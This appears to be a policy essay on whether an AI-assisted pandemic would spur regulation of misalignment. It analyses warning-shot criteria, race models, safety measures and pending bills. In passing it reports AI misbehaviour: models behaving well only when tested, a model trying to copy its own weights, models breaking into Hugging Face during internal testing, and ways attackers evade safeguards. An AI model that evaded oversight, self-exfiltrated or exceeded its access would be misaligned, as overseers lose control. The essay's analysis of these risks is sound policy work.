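### What a warning shot would need

In this debate, a "warning shot" is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act against a larger danger. Supporters of MIRI's position have set out eight criteria for a warning shot that would lead to effective action on superintelligence, and have applied them to a hypothetical pandemic that someone causes with AI's help.

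| Criterion | What it requires | How an AI-caused pandemic does |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible, because safeguards are imperfect and open-weight models keep improving |
| Timing | It comes early enough for governments to act | Doubtful, because a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continued |
| Emotional force | People feel the harm | Well |
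| Suddenness | The harm comes within a short period | Well |
| Surprise | It changes what people thought possible | Well |
| Attribution | People see AI as a cause | Badly |
| Backlash | People turn against AI development instead of wanting more of it | Badly |
| Ready response | Well-placed advocates already have a workable policy | Depends on preparation, not on the event |

Attribution is difficult because scientists often cannot establish where a pandemic began, as the disputes over Covid-19 and the 1918 flu show. Even if investigators proved that someone had released a virus deliberately, the virus might show no sign that software had helped to design it. An AI company's records might not help either, because companies tend to keep conversations for longer if their software has flagged them as dangerous, and a conversation that got past the safeguards may not have been saved. A careful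 attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models.

A backlash against AI is doubtful. Developers have promised medical advances for years, and doctors and scientists would use AI to fight the outbreak, so many people would see it as part of the remedy. Governments might also focus on vaccines and disease surveillance, which are sensible precautions against the next pandemic but would not restrain AI development.

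These judgements fit a pandemic better than a small attack. The attribution criterion requires only that people see AI as a cause, and news of a suspect's conversations with a chatbot could be enough. An attack on the scale of the anthrax letters might therefore meet this criterion more easily than a pandemic that killed millions, though it would frighten fewer people.

Backlash against AI companies is harder to predict. In June the government issued an order against one company over a single jailbreak, which suggests that officials would readily act against a company after a deadly attack. But the order only restricted who could use the company's models, and the government soon withdrew it. Even if officials were very angry with an AI company, they could still treat the problem as one of access.

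### Covid-19 as a practice run

Soares had made a similar argument in a forum post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), where he called biosecurity policy after Covid-19 a practice run for AI. Research that makes viruses more dangerous has few supporters and no large industry behind it. Yet governments had not agreed to ban it, even after the pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Soares concluded that they would do even worse with AI, where companies expect huge profits and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

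The American record has improved a little since he wrote. In July 2026 the White House banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments, but that was more than six years after the pandemic began. The ban is some evidence that governments can learn from such events, though they may still learn too slowly for a technology that changes every few months.

In reply to the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, pointed out that Covid-19 is a single case. Governments sometimes handle a hard problem well and an easier one badly, so he thought there might still be a 10% chance of a sane response to AI. Other commenters suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as successes. One cited researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. That would suggest AI is hard to limit, because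 a great many people want it.

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, objected that governments were the wrong audience. They hoped a warning shot would convince AI companies that the danger was real and lead them to put more effort into alignment. This might well happen after a model misbehaved by itself. After a biological attack, a company would more likely improve its filters and identity checks first, because those would have failed.

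Eli Lifland, another forecaster, argued that the event need not resemble what people fear most, provided that someone has a plan ready. He made a rough estimate of the chance that warning shots would turn a disastrous future into a good one:

75% (one happens) × 50% (a good plan exists) × 35% (its supporters have enough influence) × 5% (the plan changes the outcome) ≈ 0.66%

Lifland considered this high for a single way of reducing the risk. The figures were quick guesses, but they show where the plan could fail. He thought the last step was the weakest, because even if governments adopted the plan, it would probably not be enough.

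Oliver Habryka added that people might blame one company's chief executive and draw no conclusion about AI in general. This seems quite likely after a biological attack traced to a hosted model. Congress could summon the executive, and competitors could say that their own safeguards would have stopped the attack. The resulting law might require every company to copy the best existing filter.

### Why fear might not slow a race

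Even if an attack convinced everyone that AI was dangerous, competition might keep developers racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all the mental work people do. The winner takes nearly everything. If the system turns out to be misaligned, the disaster hurts both countries equally. In the simplest case, where the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

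Going first = (chance the system is safe × value of the prize) − (chance it is unsafe × cost of the disaster) − cost of the investment

Going second = − (chance it is unsafe × cost of the disaster)

A country faces the same expected loss from a disaster whether or not it goes first, so that loss doesn't affect the comparison. It does better by going first whenever the expected prize is worth more than the investment.

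Suppose that the prize is worth 100, the investment costs 10 and the system has an even chance of being safe. If a disaster would cost each country 50, going first is worth 15 and going second is worth −25. If a disaster would cost each country 1,000, going first is worth −460 and going second is worth −500. Going first is better by 40 in both cases, even though in the second case both countries would be much better off if nobody deployed the system. Tan calls the set of such situations the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

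Tan concludes that a warning shot, such as a group using open-weight models to make a new pathogen, would not slow the race by itself. It might make everyone expect a disaster to be more harmful, but in Tan's argument that harm cancels out of each country's decision whether to race. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each country thought its own system safer than its rival's, because the prospect of a more harmful disaster would give each a stronger reason to get there first.

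The result depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy anyway and the risk will be the same. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds back may prevent the war altogether, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. The same would be true of AI if one country's restraint led the other to hold back. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which both countries can settle on caution if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that that model describes a choice made before the race, and that the race is now under way. But governments can still negotiate during a race, so this does not rule out cooperation.

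The model also fits a biological attack poorly. The disaster in it comes from a misaligned system, and the two countries would learn little from a terrorist's use of a chatbot about how likely or damaging such a disaster would be. A law could also slow all American developers at once, which would ease the race among them but not the one with China.

Tan accepts that a warning shot could help if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could make a developer deposit money before deploying a system, and keep the money if the developer deployed it without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice what the disaster would cost each country, which nobody could pay for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless deployments. Governments could also agree to share the winner's gains, so that coming second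 would be less frightening. Neither idea would be an obvious answer to a biological attack, so someone would have to be promoting it before the attack.

### Measure by measure

How justified the worry is depends on which measures the government adopts. The ratings below are rough judgements that assume officials carry out each measure competently.

| Measure | Against misuse | Against misalignment | Why |
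|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Strong | Slight | It could stop a dangerous order from a person or an AI agent, but it does not change the model |
| User verification | Strong for hosted models | Almost none | A misaligned model can cause harm while working for an honest user |
| Limits on open-weight models | Moderate | Moderate | Nobody can recall a published model, but the most capable models are closed |
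| Testing before release | Strong if it covers biology | Moderate | Testers can look for deception as well as dangerous knowledge, but the company may already be using the model |
| Power to halt a model | Strong for hosted models | Strong if it covers unreleased models | The same order can stop either kind of harm once someone has noticed it |
| Security for model weights | Strong against theft | Moderate | Thieves cannot strip the safeguards from a model they cannot steal, and a model has more trouble copying itself elsewhere |
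| Limits on internal use | Slight | Strong | Few attackers work at AI companies, but a misaligned model could do harm there before release |
| Alignment research | Mixed | Strong if it succeeds | A model that follows instructions better is also more useful to an attacker |

Synthesis screening and user verification are two of the measures closest to ready, but they do the least about misalignment. Alignment research and limits on internal use, which address misalignment most directly, would seem to have nothing to do with a terrorist. The worry that the response would neglect misalignment is therefore most justified for the first few months after an attack, when officials would adopt whatever measures were ready.

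Testing introduced after an attack might cover only misuse, or it might eventually cover misalignment too. To check for misuse, testers ask whether a model can solve laboratory problems that would stop a novice. To check for misalignment, they might give it a task that it can complete only by cheating and watch what it does. Both require skilled staff and early access to the model, so a testing body set up after an attack could later add misalignment tests. But these are harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it can tell that it is being tested. An agency with a new budget for biology would have little reason to start with them.

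Halting a model is more a legal problem than a technical one, since the company switches off the same servers whether the cause is misuse or misalignment. According to *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), the text of the kill-switch bill defines a loss of control to cover only actions that the developer did not intend. That definition suits misalignment better than misuse. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the shutdown power more broadly, as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". If the bill used that test throughout, officials could act without first deciding whether the terrorist or the model was to blame.

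*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people can deliberately misuse a very powerful AI system only if it is aligned well enough to carry out their plans. A dictator, for example, could not rely on a system that ignored orders. Progress on alignment might therefore make misuse easier, though the paper treats this as a trade-off that varies with the circumstances, not as an unavoidable dilemma. Developers try to avoid the trade-off by training models to follow most instructions but refuse harmful ones. After an attack, work on refusals would attract the most money. That work would help against terrorists, but a model that always refused to help them might still deceive its developer.

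In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher give a larger example of how the levels of the two dangers can differ. They rate four possible futures separately for the risk of misuse and the risk that people lose control of AI.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to stop AI development, then halt it | Low | Low |
| The US government races to build advanced AI itself | High | Low |
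| Private companies continue with little regulation | High | High |
| Countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low |

Barnett and Scher favour a halt, so it is unsurprising that they rate it best. But their rating of the government project makes sense even to someone who disagrees with them about the size of the risks, because a government that took over AI development after an attack could keep the best models away from terrorists while building more powerful ones as fast as it could.

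### Models that never leave the company

A developer usually trains a model, tests it and lets its own staff use it before any customer does. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover these stages. This matters little for misuse, because the company knows its employees and not releasing a dangerous model is an effective way to keep it from terrorists. But a misaligned model can cause harm without a malicious user, and inside the company it might be able to reach source code, large amounts of computing power and the systems that train its successors.

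The Hugging Face break-in shows that this is a practical problem. It involved an unreleased model in an internal test, so a rule requiring government approval before release would not have applied. OpenAI was testing what its models could do, and such a rule would make companies do more of that testing. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore need their own safety rules.

Most current proposals depend on a model's release, including the early reviews under President Trump's executive order and the approvals the MONITOR Act would require. The kill-switch bill has a similar gap because it exempts structured testing and systems that outside customers cannot use. Roll Call reports that the bill would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide in detail which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The agency could settle doubtful cases but could not remove an exemption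 written into the law.

There are some exceptions. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. The law gives officials some information but no power to stop a company from using a model. The White House framework limits employees' access only once a government review begins.

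Stricter release rules could also widen the gap. A company that could not sell a model might still use it to write code and do research. The public and outside researchers would see only weaker models and have less warning of what was coming. If officials judged a model too dangerous to release because of the information it could provide about viruses, they should also ask whether the company could use it safely. After a biological attack, they might well assume that withholding the model from the public had solved the problem.

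Companies have reasonable objections to rules on internal use. They have to run a model to find out what it does, and they produce many versions during training. If they needed approval for each one, work would stop every day. Government inspectors would also see valuable trade secrets. A narrower rule could apply only when a company wanted to connect a new model to the internet, let it change the software that monitors it, or leave it to work for long periods without supervision. A misaligned model could do the most damage in those situations, and they arise far less often than new versions do.

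The rules on dangerous pathogens once had a similar gap. After 2001, Congress focused on keeping the wrong people out of laboratories, and special rules for trusted insiders did not take effect until 2013. A misaligned model inside an AI company would be a new kind of insider, and background checks on the company's customers would not detect it.

### Could the response go further than the attack?

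The response would probably not ignore misalignment altogether, because members of Congress have already responded to models that misbehaved, even though no one had died. The kill-switch bill is one example. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes another, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in September. It would give NIST, the federal standards agency, a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. These organisations would keep an up-to-date inventory of their agents, check what the agents did and store records that nobody could alter. A bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

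After an attack, the sponsors could try to add these texts to a larger package. They might find allies in industry, since the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and several other companies support the Stop Rogue AI Act. But the bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and they concern the customers who use agents, not the developers who train them. Good records would help catch a misaligned agent after it had acted. NIST would also have to write the standards while building the new system for DNA screening, and it may already be short of money for that system.

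Sabin also notes that Washington was slow to respond to the incidents and that other AI bills had made little progress. In the same week that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill, American officials were urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. So far, incidents without victims have led to bills but no federal law. A biological attack would put more pressure on Congress to pass such bills, even though the attack would have a different cause from the incidents.

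An attack would also get the attention of people who have thought little about misalignment. A national security official might dismiss a report that a model had tried to copy its own weights as a curious fault the company had fixed. The same official would take a biological weapon seriously and want to know what other models could do. The testers, legal powers and secure facilities that followed could later help against misaligned systems. Barnett and Scher make a similar case for building the means to stop AI development, arguing that the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI would also be useful against terrorism.

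Advocates could try to widen the response to cover misalignment. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that officials who already wanted a war in Iraq used the September 11 attacks to get one. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians might similarly use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough people in government were ready.

Iraq shows that this can work, but it is a poor example to follow. Officials linked the war to a threat that the evidence did not support, and public trust fell when the facts came out. Advocates who blamed a terrorist's attack on misalignment would run the same risk. They could honestly argue that the attack showed the government knew little about the most capable models and had few legal means to stop one. This narrower argument would hold whether the next danger came from a user or from a model.

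Laws written after one kind of disaster have often helped with another. Project BioShield's emergency powers were useful against Covid-19 because Congress had not limited them to deliberate attacks. A shutdown law could be similarly useful if it were based on the harm a system might do, whether a person or the system itself was responsible, and if it covered models that companies had not released. A law that applied only when a terrorist had used a commercial chatbot would not have covered the incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.
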